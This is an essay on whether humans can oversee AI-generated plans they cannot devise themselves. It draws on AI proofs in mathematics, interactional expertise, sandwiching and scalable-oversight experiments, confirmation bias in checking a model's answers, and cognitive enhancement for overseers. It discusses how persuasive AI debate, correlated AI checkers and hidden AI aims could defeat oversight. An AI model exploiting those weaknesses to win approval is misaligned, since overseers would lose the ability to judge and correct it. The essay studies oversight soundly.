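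Others think this misses the point of mathematics. In the 1990s, William Thurston argued that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage calls the proof "Amazing!" and also tells students that the goal is understanding.

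Terence Tao, one of the 25, argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), based on a lecture he gave in July, that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs. By this he means explaining, refereeing and publishing them, and finally *canonicalization*, in which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". The quasi-Riemann result has been through part of this process, while the Riemann proof has barely started it.

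The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make a stronger claim, that a proof must be intelligible. If they are right, the Lean code is excellent evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it is not a proof. The dispute is partly about what the word "proof" means. Under either definition, people can use the theorem without an explanation, but they need one to build on the argument.

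The proxy argument matters more for oversight. Until recently, people could rarely prove a hard theorem without understanding it, so a proof was good evidence of understanding as well as of truth. Because of AI, a proof is no longer good evidence of understanding. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission to the 2027 conference must therefore include a video in which an author explains the work.

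The rule gives authors a reason to learn what is in their papers, but a video is a weak test of understanding. An author could read out an explanation that an AI wrote, much as an overseer could repeat a lesson on collateral sensitivity without being able to apply it. Asking the author live questions that they haven't seen before would reveal more.

### What carries over to plans

An overseer is more like the people who want to use the theorem than those who want to understand it. She needs to know whether the plan is safe, and if a machine could prove that it was, she could reasonably approve it without learning why. However, a checker needs an exact statement of what people want, and most plans don't have one. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and experts had vetted the formal version before Alpöge had a proof of it. By contrast, a goal such as "Fewer patients should die of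 resistant infections" doesn't specify the period, the comparison or how much harm to other patients is acceptable.

Even with an exact goal, the proof would be about a model of the hospitals. An AI could prove that its antibiotic schedule halves resistant infections in a model where every species becomes more vulnerable to gentamicin. Any proof checker would accept the proof, but the schedule would still do harm on wards with *Acinetobacter*. Only laboratory tests and patient records can show whether the model is accurate.

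Formal methods could still help expose such an assumption. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist with no training in mathematics, believed he had solved a well-known problem about magic squares. A journal's reviewer doubted it and advised him to put the argument into Lean. He did, with AI agents writing most of the code. In the process he had to state separately a claim his manuscript had passed over, and he saw that he had no proof of it. Similarly, an AI that had to list every assumption behind the schedule would have to write down that all species respond alike. The physician could then ask a microbiologist about that assumption.

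Some parts of a plan may have requirements that can be stated exactly. A checker could confirm that the schedule never exceeds a patient's dose limit or calls for more of a drug than the pharmacy holds. Some software already has partial guarantees of this kind. *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (Leangineering, 2026) describes a complete web application written in Lean. The developer proved only a few of its properties and checked the rest of the application with ordinary tests.

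Writing even a simple requirement takes care. Suppose the physician wants no patient to switch to gentamicin without a test showing that it works on their bacteria. For every patient $p$ and day $t$, she might write:

$$\text{switch}(p, t) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{test}(p, t') = \text{susceptible} \quad \text{for some day } t' \le t$$

A checker could prove that the AI's scheduling program always obeys this rule. But a test from two years ago would satisfy the rule, even though the patient may have a different infection now. This is the same kind of mistake as the zero in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. She can fix it by requiring a test from the last three days, but only if she notices the problem. She also needs to know enough about resistance to ask for a test at all. So a proof checker could save her much of the work of checking the plan, but she would need some of the same concepts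 to write the requirements.

When no exact statement is available, people can rely on trials. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. They had good evidence that it relieved pain, so they had no reason to wait for the explanation. But a trial is evidence only about conditions like those in the trial, whereas a theorem covers every case it is stated for.

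Hospitals also change. If a new resistant strain appears halfway through the schedule, a checker can confirm that the plan still meets its written requirements, but not that those requirements are still the right ones. If nobody understands why the schedule worked, the staff will have little basis for deciding whether to continue, change or stop it.

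## Can people judge work they cannot do?

A proof checker can settle only questions that someone has stated exactly, so people will have to judge most plans themselves. The physician couldn't have designed the antibiotic schedule, but she may not need to if people can judge work they can't do.

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish two kinds of expertise in *Expertise Revisited I*. People with *contributory expertise* can do the work of a field, such as building its instruments or making its calculations. People with *interactional expertise* can't, but they have talked with practitioners for so long that they speak the field's language fluently and follow its reasoning. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) says that peer review, review committees and specialist journalism rely on this second kind.

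The idea grew out of a dispute about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would never have human-like intelligence without bodies. The AI researcher Doug Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman severely disabled from birth who had become fluent through conversation. Harry Collins concluded that a language of tennis could not develop without people who play, but that someone who has never played could learn it from them.

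### Passing as a physicist

Collins tested the idea on himself, as he recounts in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016). In 1972 he began interviewing physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences and workshops, and spent more time with them than with any other group, including other sociologists. He still couldn't do a calculation or help build a detector.

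Collins's test was an *imitation game*, based on the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions. Collins, who is not a physicist, answered them by email, and so did a second physicist in the field. Nine other specialists read both sets of answers and tried to pick out Collins. Seven couldn't tell, and two wrongly chose the physicist.

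Other versions of the game suggest that this ability comes from hearing a group talk. Blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind, because blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk. According to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), people also couldn't tell someone colour-blind from someone with normal vision by talking to them about colour.

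Collins's result is impressive, but it concerns one man who had known the field for over thirty years, and it shows only that his answers read like a physicist's. Nobody asked him to find a mistake in someone else's work, which an overseer has to do.

### Marking other people's answers

A second game, in 2015, came closer to an overseer's task. Collins answered eight new questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his research. Collins mixed the answers together in random order, and several groups then marked them. The maximum score was 32.

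| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by two other physicists | Marked by two social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 22 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 18 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 18 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his research | 17 | 11 | 18 | 19 |

The marks Collins gave are more relevant to oversight than the marks he received. He scored the specialists' answers ten points above the astronomers', and the specialists themselves put the gap at eight. So he could tell good answers from poor ones in a field where he couldn't do the work. The two physicists from other specialties put the gap at only four points, and one of them marked almost at random. The groups were very small, but the results suggest that a hospital board shouldn't assume an eminent scientist from a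 neighbouring field will make a good overseer.

Collins also made a mistake. One question was about why a future detector would be built underground. He thought the main reason was to escape the changing gravitational pull of air moved by the wind, so he confidently marked down correct answers, believing the physicists had all got it wrong. His answer had been correct a decade earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground matter more. He was still fluent, but he had been spending less time with physicists and had missed the change.

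An overseer could easily make the same mistake with a superhuman plan, which may depend on a concept that goes beyond what anyone in her field believes. Collins (2016) argues in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that people acquire expertise by socialising with experts, but if only an AI has the concept, there are no experts to socialise with. She could talk to the AI, but she would become fluent only in its account of the concept and would miss whatever that account leaves out.

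### Choosing whom to believe

People who can't assess a piece of work may still be able to assess whoever did it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, their interests, their track records, whether other experts agree with them, and how other experts appraise them. Goldman was writing about human experts, and some of this evidence is much weaker when the expert is an AI that no human can match.

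#### Arguments

A novice can sometimes check an argument's premises and see whether they support the conclusion. When she can't, Goldman suggests that she watch the experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth replies may reflect only debating skill. This warning applies much more strongly to AI, which already out-argues skilled human persuaders. An overseer should treat an AI's success in debate as very weak evidence that it is right.

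A novice can still judge a plan by checking its premises, if she can learn enough to do so. Goldman sets this option aside by assuming that novices can't become experts before they have to decide. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that he and later philosophers avoided it because training gives experts a significant edge. Teach-then-approve is meant to remove that edge only for the few premises that determine whether the plan is safe.

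#### Agreement and appraisal

A second expert's agreement counts only if that expert is at least partly independent. Suppose expert $X$ believes that a plan is safe, and expert $Y$ agrees. By Goldman's analysis, $Y$'s agreement multiplies the odds that the plan is safe by

$$\frac{P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ believes it is safe, and it is})}{P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ believes it is safe, and it is not})}$$

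If $Y$ goes along with $X$ just as often when $X$ is wrong, this ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing.

Suppose an AI approves 90% of safe plans and 30% of unsafe ones, and the overseer thinks a plan has a 50% chance of being safe. The AI's approval raises her confidence to 75%. Approval from a second system that is equally reliable but makes its mistakes independently would raise it to 90%. Approval from any number of copies of the first AI that repeat its mistakes would leave it at 75%.

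Goldman treats qualifications as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. No human examiner can certify an AI's answers that go beyond human knowledge, but people can judge parts of a plan. A microbiologist could confirm that the AI had read the laboratory results correctly without being able to vouch for the whole schedule.

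#### Interests

An overseer can ask what an expert stands to gain without understanding the expert's field. Goldman cites a review of published studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A hospital board can find out who built an AI and how much the builder earns if the plan goes ahead, but it will find it much harder to learn what the AI itself is trying to achieve.

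#### Track record

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone who is there on the day can see whether the prediction came true. A hospital board could likewise compare an AI's past forecasts with what happened on the wards, without understanding how the AI made them. The comparison works no matter how far the AI surpasses human experts.

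An AI's good record on ordinary plans is weak evidence about a new kind of plan, or about a disaster too rare to have appeared in the record. Developers also replace their models often. Goldman argues that someone trained by proven experts probably has similar expertise, but the same inference is riskier for a new model, which may fail on tasks that the old one handled well.

### Answers from a model that knows more

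Researchers can measure how well people oversee a more knowledgeable AI only if someone knows the right answers. In 2021, Cotra proposed an experiment called *sandwiching*, which uses a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then judge the result. If a method works in these trials, people might be able to trust it on tasks for which there are no experts.

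Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simple version with answer keys in place of experts. Some participants answered exam questions on specialist subjects, while others answered questions about a 5,000-word story with only five minutes for each question. All could chat with a language model that made frequent mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. The experiment had only five people per task and 100 questions. The team excluded one person from each group who had outscored the model without help, because the design requires people who know less than the model.

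*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data that seemed to show people could catch errors in answers they couldn't have produced. On the exam questions, people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. The paper suggests that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

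This strategy can produce good scores. Suppose a woman knows 40 of 100 answers, and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. She can expect to score 55 if she guesses among four options on the other 60, or 82 if she accepts the model's answers to them. A score of 82 is 12 points more than the model gets alone, even though she hasn't caught any errors on questions she couldn't already answer. Her advantage over the model disappears once the model correctly answers every question she can. The reanalysis isn't conclusive, because people may have had longer conversations about harder questions.

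Recchia and colleagues also ran two studies with a 2023 version of GPT-4, in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people estimated how likely each of two answers was, before and after talking to the model, which got 75% of the questions right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on questions that the model got wrong, but not overall. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a loss of accuracy a third as large on the questions it got right would cancel the gain. Reading both arguments could still be worthwhile for an overseer if approving a dangerous plan does far more harm than rejecting a safe one.

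In the second study, participants checked the model's longer answers by searching online, and some also had the model's advice on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This fits *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A physician who knows that an AI is usually right might check a bad plan and become more confident in it.

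As AI systems improve, an overseer will find it harder to do better than approving every plan. Suppose 95 of 100 plans are sound, and she catches four of the five bad ones but wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. She decides correctly about 94 times, slightly less often than someone who approves everything. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any method of oversight with deferring to the model. That comparison should consider harm as well as the number of mistakes, because a hospital might accept losing five sound plans to avoid four dangerous ones.

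### When the judges can do the work

Being able to do the work doesn't guarantee good judgement either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. An AI wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Other researchers would match them an estimated 77% of the time. No other frontier model tested scored clearly better than chance. AI systems have recently proved famous theorems, so they can evidently be much better at doing research than at predicting which research ideas experts will value.

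The human figure covers only pairs that Baig and colleagues kept because a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time. In the discussions, 17% of disagreements came from misreading a proposal and 23% from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The test also measures agreement between experts, who could all prefer the worse proposal.

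Discussion alone did not increase agreement among the researchers, which was 49% overall afterwards. But when researchers were strongly confident after a discussion, they agreed 68% of the time with colleagues who had not taken part. That figure is based on only 65 comparisons. If it is confirmed, a review panel should record how confident each member is after the discussion and give more weight to the confident verdicts.

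### Fluency without error-spotting

The main objection to relying on interactional expertise is that people can learn to talk like experts without learning to notice when an expert is wrong. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* asks what it means to learn the language of a way of life in which one can't fully take part. Someone who has built detectors has seen them fail in many ways, some of which may never have come up in conversation with people who only talk about them.

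Experts also use knowledge that isn't in the text they are judging. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to gravitational waves he claimed to have found years earlier. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it, because Weber had lost credibility with other physicists. To an outsider, the paper looks like a contribution that might win a Nobel Prize. By 2015, Collins had lost much of his sense of whom to take seriously. He roughly knew only 20 of the 45 people whose emails he saved in the first two days after a detector picked up a signal that September.

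Collins replies that referees and managers of technical projects are in a similar position, and that institutions rely on their judgement all the time. The comparison is fair, but these people rely on more than fluency. Referees have usually done closely related work, and they still make mistakes, as when two journals rejected Morley's correct explanation of the magnetic stripes on the sea floor. Managers can question several specialists separately, stop a project that is going badly, and judge early results, much as a restaurant critic who can't cook can judge a dish by tasting it.

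An overseer has to decide on a plan before seeing its results. A hospital board could help her by letting her approve the schedule for two or three wards first, question microbiologists who had no part in it, and stop it if the early results are bad.

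## Could overseers be enhanced instead of taught?

Some people who worry about advanced AI think that better lessons will not be enough, and that humanity should first make people more intelligent. The best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, compares AI researchers to alchemists, who could not tell real knowledge of how to make gold from a convincing feeling that they had it. It argues that researchers trying to make a powerful AI want what people want have "no way of checking whether an AI-generated alignment proposal is safe or effective". It calls humans "pre-aligned" because even the smartest share most people's basic motives. It suggests that people a step or two beyond Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves, and expect an idea to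 work only when it would.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on the idea, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) that people usually learn by trial and error, but nobody can learn that way from a mistake that kills everyone, so they have to understand the problem in advance. He accepts that some of the people made smarter would build dangerous AI faster. He replies that a society that turns talent to bad ends also needs more brainpower to correct itself, which is possible but hardly settles the matter.

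The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart made almost the opposite diagnosis in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He thought that a person's effectiveness had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited", and wanted to improve people's physical tools, language, methods and training instead. By language he meant the concepts people use to divide up the world, so teaching an overseer a new concept would count as augmenting her.

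An overseer may be unable to judge an AI's plan because she can't read the material fast enough, hold enough of it in mind at once, or reason correctly from it. Or she may lack a concept she needs to understand it.

### Tools and assistants

Engelbart imagined an architect whose computer warns him that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect already knows what glare is, and the computer does geometry that he couldn't do in his head. An AI assistant could read every laboratory report in a hospital network and list the wards where *Acinetobacter* grows. That would save a physician weeks of reading and keep the facts in front of her. But she would have to know that the species mattered, or have an assistant that could identify it as important.

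AI assistants can improve results far more than any drug. In the 2022 oversight trial, even an unreliable language model raised people's scores by up to 36 percentage points. But much of that gain came from the model's knowledge, and the Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse once they no longer had it.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) contrasts handing a task to a machine with using the machine to develop new ways of thinking. One of its examples is a type-design program in which a neural network has learned controls for changes such as making a font bolder. By adjusting the boldness control, a designer may come to see what boldness involves. Similarly, a physician could learn about collateral sensitivity from a simulator that let her change the species and watch resistance rise or fall. Such a tool can supply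 a missing concept, but it is still a way of teaching.

### Who checks the assistant?

If the assistant also does the reasoning and tells the physician that the schedule is safe, she is trusting the assistant instead of the planner. The usual reply is that the assistant can be weaker than the planner and easier to check. Holden Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* includes the hope that people could use limited AIs, or AIs that check one another, to keep stronger ones safe.

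A weaker assistant may be enough because finding a fault can take less ability than devising a plan. The physician, for example, could reject a schedule she couldn't have invented. People can also test a program far more thoroughly than they can test a person. In an afternoon, a program could work through the 3,000 cases needed to look for a one-in-1,000 danger, and it could do so again after every update, although someone would still have to know the right answers.

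The reply works best when the assistant finds a problem. If it names a ward where the schedule would do harm, the physician can check the ward's records instead of trusting the assistant. If it finds nothing, she has only its test record to rely on. A weaker model that had never encountered collateral sensitivity would approve the original schedule for the same reason she would have, so someone would have to teach the assistant too. Karnofsky also warns of a "first contact problem", in which methods that work on roughly human-level AIs may stop working on AIs far beyond that level.

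### Stimulant drugs

Doctors can already prescribe stimulants, and some healthy people take them to work or study harder. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of people who were not short of sleep. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move an average person ahead of about 58% of people not taking the drug. Modafinil improved it by 0.12, and d-amphetamine had no effect. The largest gains, a little over 0.4, were in recall and sustained attention with methylphenidate.

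Those studies mostly used simple tests. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults a harder problem. They had to choose which items to pack in a bag with a weight limit so that the total value was as high as possible. Planners face this kind of problem when they divide a scarce drug among wards. Each person took methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine and a placebo on different days.

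People found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But on methylphenidate, they spent about as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. On all three drugs, each move added less value, and people's first full bags were more haphazard. People who were most efficient on the placebo tended to be below average on the drugs, while those who were least efficient tended to be above average. The study tested one dose in 40 people, but its results are discouraging for a board that picks its best people as overseers.

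The trial closest to an overseer's lesson is *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025). 75 students studied four short texts on unfamiliar subjects for 35 minutes and took an exam the next day. Those who took methylphenidate before studying averaged 39.4 points out of 72, compared with 37.8 for those who took only a placebo. The difference could easily be chance. But it is about a sixth of a standard deviation, close to the small benefit that Roberts and colleagues found, and groups of about 25 are too small to detect a benefit of that size. Even if the drug caused the difference, a gain of 1.6 points would not make a failed lesson successful.

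Some clinicians are more enthusiastic. *Multidisciplinary cognitive performance optimization for mission-critical decision makers* recommends considering stimulants in nearly every case where there is no medical reason against them, mainly to reduce fatigue and improve attention and processing speed. That may be sensible for someone who has to make a decision at the end of a night shift. But the review *Sleep deprivation* warns that repeated doses of modafinil could make tired people overconfident in their abilities, which would add to the existing problem of overseers who overrate their understanding. In a chess trial discussed in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, the gains from stimulants seemed to come from players taking longer over their moves, and an overseer could take more time without a drug.

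### Brain stimulation

Researchers have also tried to improve memory by passing a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 trials in healthy adults that compared real with sham stimulation during the same training. Real stimulation improved working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, by 0.19 standard deviations. The gain was 0.42 on the tasks people had practised and 0.13 on other working-memory tasks, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Only one of the 40 sets of results assessed had a low risk of bias.

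*Sorting the mind* (Liu and Li, 2026) found that stimulating a nerve in the ear had a similar effect on working memory and attention (0.19), but a larger average effect across all mental abilities (0.41).

Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) tested learning more directly in *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*. Over five days, 72 adults learned made-up arithmetic, using a procedure for some problems and memorising the answers to others. Those who received stimulation at the front of the brain solved the procedural problems about half a second faster than those who received sham stimulation, who took roughly three seconds at first. Stimulation mainly helped people with weaker connections between the front and back of the brain, who would normally learn such procedures more slowly. The experiment measured speed on correct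 answers, so it doesn't show that anyone learned a procedure they would otherwise have failed to learn.

Small gains on tests like these may not mean that people have become more intelligent. According to *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, a central difficulty is finding any good reason to think that a method raises general intelligence at all.

### Why working memory could matter

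A large gain in working memory could let people learn some concepts that are now out of reach. To work out 23 × 8 in your head, you have to remember 160 while you calculate 24. Some concepts similarly require you to keep several facts in mind at once. In 2005, Graeme Halford and colleagues asked 30 academics to interpret graphs in which several variables affected one another's influence. Accuracy dropped between three variables and four, and with five the participants were guessing.

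Whether one antibiotic helps or hinders another can depend on the species, the mutation, the order of the drugs and the timing of the switch. If each factor had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations. The physician could look up any of them in a table but might never see the pattern behind them, which she would need for a case that isn't in the table. Someone who could hold all four factors in mind at once might see it. The players in the island game seem to have had the same trouble with their seven-part rule.

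People can often get around the limit on working memory by practising until they remember several parts as one. After enough repetition, you remember that 23 × 8 is 184, and chess masters recognise whole groups of pieces. Extra working memory would therefore matter most for concepts that don't divide into parts people can practise separately. Today's methods add far too little. Adults can typically repeat about seven digits, with a standard deviation of about one, so a gain of 0.19 standard deviations is about a fifth of a digit.

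### Implants and the speed of input

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain and turns them into text, speech or cursor movements. *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (Cassella, 2026) describes Casey Harrell, who has lost almost all movement and talks through an experimental implant. In 2025, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported that Harrell averaged about 56 words a minute over nearly two years of use at home. An implant tested in 2023 reached 78 words a minute but got about a quarter of the words wrong. Both implants were slower than ordinary speech, which is usually around 150 words a minute, and silent reading, which is about 240.

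Speech brain-computer interfaces are improving quickly. In September 2026, Paradromics (2026) announced that the first person with its implant had chatted with her grandchildren on the phone. But Jones (2026) explains in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* that reported accuracy can overstate how well these systems work, because it often covers only the words a system supports. If those words make up 85% of what someone wants to say, and the system gets 95% of them right, only about 81% of the person's words get through. Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* (2026) adds that developers have to collect new data from every patient, which makes it hard to offer the devices widely.

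An implant that produces 56 words a minute is life-changing for people who can't speak, but for a healthy overseer it would be slower than ordinary speech. It also sends out her own ideas, when she needs to take in the AI's.

Even a perfect input channel would save little time. A 10,000-word lesson takes about 42 minutes to read, so an implant that delivered it ten times faster would save an overseer 38 minutes. That is between a fifth and a sixtieth of the 3 to 40 hours it probably takes to learn a concept one step beyond what she already knows. Most of those hours go into working through cases, making mistakes and correcting them.

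A faster channel also can't supply a concept, because the recipient has to understand the signal. If someone can't read Finnish, sending her Finnish books more quickly won't help. Engineers could transfer an idea from AlphaZero's activations to a grandmaster's brain only if they knew which pattern of nerve signals represented the same idea, and nobody knows that. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, writing that programmers don't know what a computer could usefully send to a brain. He also estimates that a major effect on problem-solving would need more than a million connections, while current implants have fewer than 10,000. He finds links between two human brains more promising, but such a link could pass on an AI's concept only if one person had already learned it.

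### Genetic selection

Genetic selection is the method Benson-Tilsen expects to work. Researchers can add up the small effects of many gene variants into a score that explains about 12% of the differences in IQ between people. The correlation between score and IQ is therefore $\sqrt{0.12} \approx 0.35$. If doctors could produce an embryo whose score was ten standard deviations above average, its expected IQ would be higher by

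$$10 \times 0.35 = 3.5 \text{ standard deviations}$$

or about 52 points. Benson-Tilsen rounds this down to 50. The calculation assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up far beyond any score that a living person has, which nobody has tested. Scientists also don't yet know how to give such a cell the chemical marks on its DNA that healthy development requires. Among the drawbacks, he lists that the child can't consent, and a commenter on his overview fears that only a small part of the world's population would get access.

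If it worked, selection could improve both working memory and reasoning far more than any drug could. But it would be slow because, as he puts it, "the baby has to grow up".

### Enhancement against the clock

| Method | What it mainly improves | When it could help an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | Speed of input, memory and some reasoning | Now |
| Stimulants | Alertness, attention and, slightly, recall | Now |
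| Brain stimulation | Perhaps working memory, slightly | Now, if the small gains carry over to real work |
| Implants | Output, for people who can't speak | Unknown for healthy people |
| Genetic selection | Working memory and reasoning | After about 2050 |

A child conceived in 2027 would turn 25 in about 2052, and the method for enhancing such a child doesn't exist yet. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but someone who suddenly became much smarter would still need perhaps ten years to master a new field, according to an estimate in the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's overview. AI could advance a long way in that time. In the ten years to 2026, it went from beating a Go champion to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

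The advocates accept this. *If Anyone Builds It* says that enhancement can't run alongside AI development, and that governments would have to shut down the leading AI companies, then give the enhanced researchers years or decades. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, says that faster human progress in medicine would leave less reason to rush towards superhuman AI. A hospital might then have fewer superhuman plans to review. Without a halt, only the first three rows of the table could matter in time, and of those, only AI assistants have a large effect.

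Enhanced overseers would still need lessons. Einstein needed far less evidence than his colleagues to arrive at general relativity, but he still needed some. No amount of intelligence would let a physician deduce from a summary of the schedule that *Acinetobacter* responds differently from *Pseudomonas*. Researchers had to grow the bacteria and measure their responses to find this out, and someone would have to tell her the result.

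## Can teaching keep pace with deployment?

An organisation whose AI proposes hundreds of plans a month may need many lessons at once, and new plans will keep arriving while its reviewers study. A simple formula gives the number of people who would be learning at any time:

$$L = N \times s \times r \times T$$

$N$ is the number of plans per month, $s$ the share that need a new concept, $r$ the number of reviewers per plan and $T$ the months of study. Suppose there are 200 plans a month, 5% of them need a new concept, and each of those needs three reviewers who study for three months. Then

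$$200 \times 0.05 \times 3 \times 3 = 90$$

people are studying full-time. Ten plans a month need teaching, so 30 people start a course each month, and three months' worth of them are studying at once.

| Change to the example | People studying |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| 400 plans a month | 180 |
| 20% of plans need a new concept | 360 |
| One reviewer per plan | 30 |
| One week of study | 7 |
| 18 months of study | 540 |
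| A quarter of learners fail, so four start for every three needed | 120 |
| Each new concept serves five plans | 18 |

Estimates of the study time for a new concept run from a few hours to a year and a half, the widest range of any term. The share of plans that people need a new concept to judge is the least certain term, and it will probably rise as AI systems improve.

Teaching can keep pace with deployment much more easily when people can use the same concept to judge many plans. A physician who has learned about collateral sensitivity can also judge next year's antibiotic schedules, without the delay of another course. But she has to stay in the job and remember what she learned, and the later schedules have to use the same concept.

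### Money and delay

A large organisation could afford 90 learners. At an assumed $200,000 per person per year, they would cost $18 million a year, or $150,000 for each plan that needs teaching. The median OpenAI researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That is $600,000 over 250 working days, so the learners would cost about as much as the agents used by 30 such researchers.

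Spending more does much less to reduce delay. Each month's ten plans still wait three months, so 30 plans are on hold at any time, however many learners the organisation hires. Better tutors might shorten the course, and reviewers could divide several concepts among themselves, but each learner still has to do her own practice.

Delays also add up when each plan builds on the results of the last. Suppose an AI improves a factory in steps that each take a month to carry out and each need a new concept that takes three months to teach. A company that teaches the concept before each step finishes three steps a year, while a rival that doesn't wait finishes twelve. Hiring more learners doesn't help, because the AI needs the results of one step before it can propose the next, and nobody can study the concept behind the next step until then.

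Teaching could start before a plan is finished. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits before an agent starts, plan the work with it, watch it as it runs and review the finished work. A reviewer who helps with the planning might come across an unfamiliar concept before there is anything to approve. Starting early saves time only if planning is slow, and an AI may need just a few minutes to plan.

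### Output is growing faster than review

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much of the company's research its agents now do. In March, agents working without human help completed 23% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46% (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

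People still often intervene in agents' work. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully over an earlier six-month period needed at least one human intervention. But each researcher now has more agent work to oversee. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and over two thirds of researchers had, on average, at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. The change is smaller outside OpenAI. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at least once a week.

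Most of this work is coding, testing and troubleshooting, so it is better evidence of how many plans there are than of how many require a new concept to judge. The best evidence on what happens to review when output grows quickly comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed code changes. Ten months after the order, the average developer was proposing 2.09 times as many changes as before, and AI had written about 90% of all changes. AI alone multiplied the number of proposed changes by somewhere between 1.5 and the full 2.09.

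The total number of changes more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half.

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
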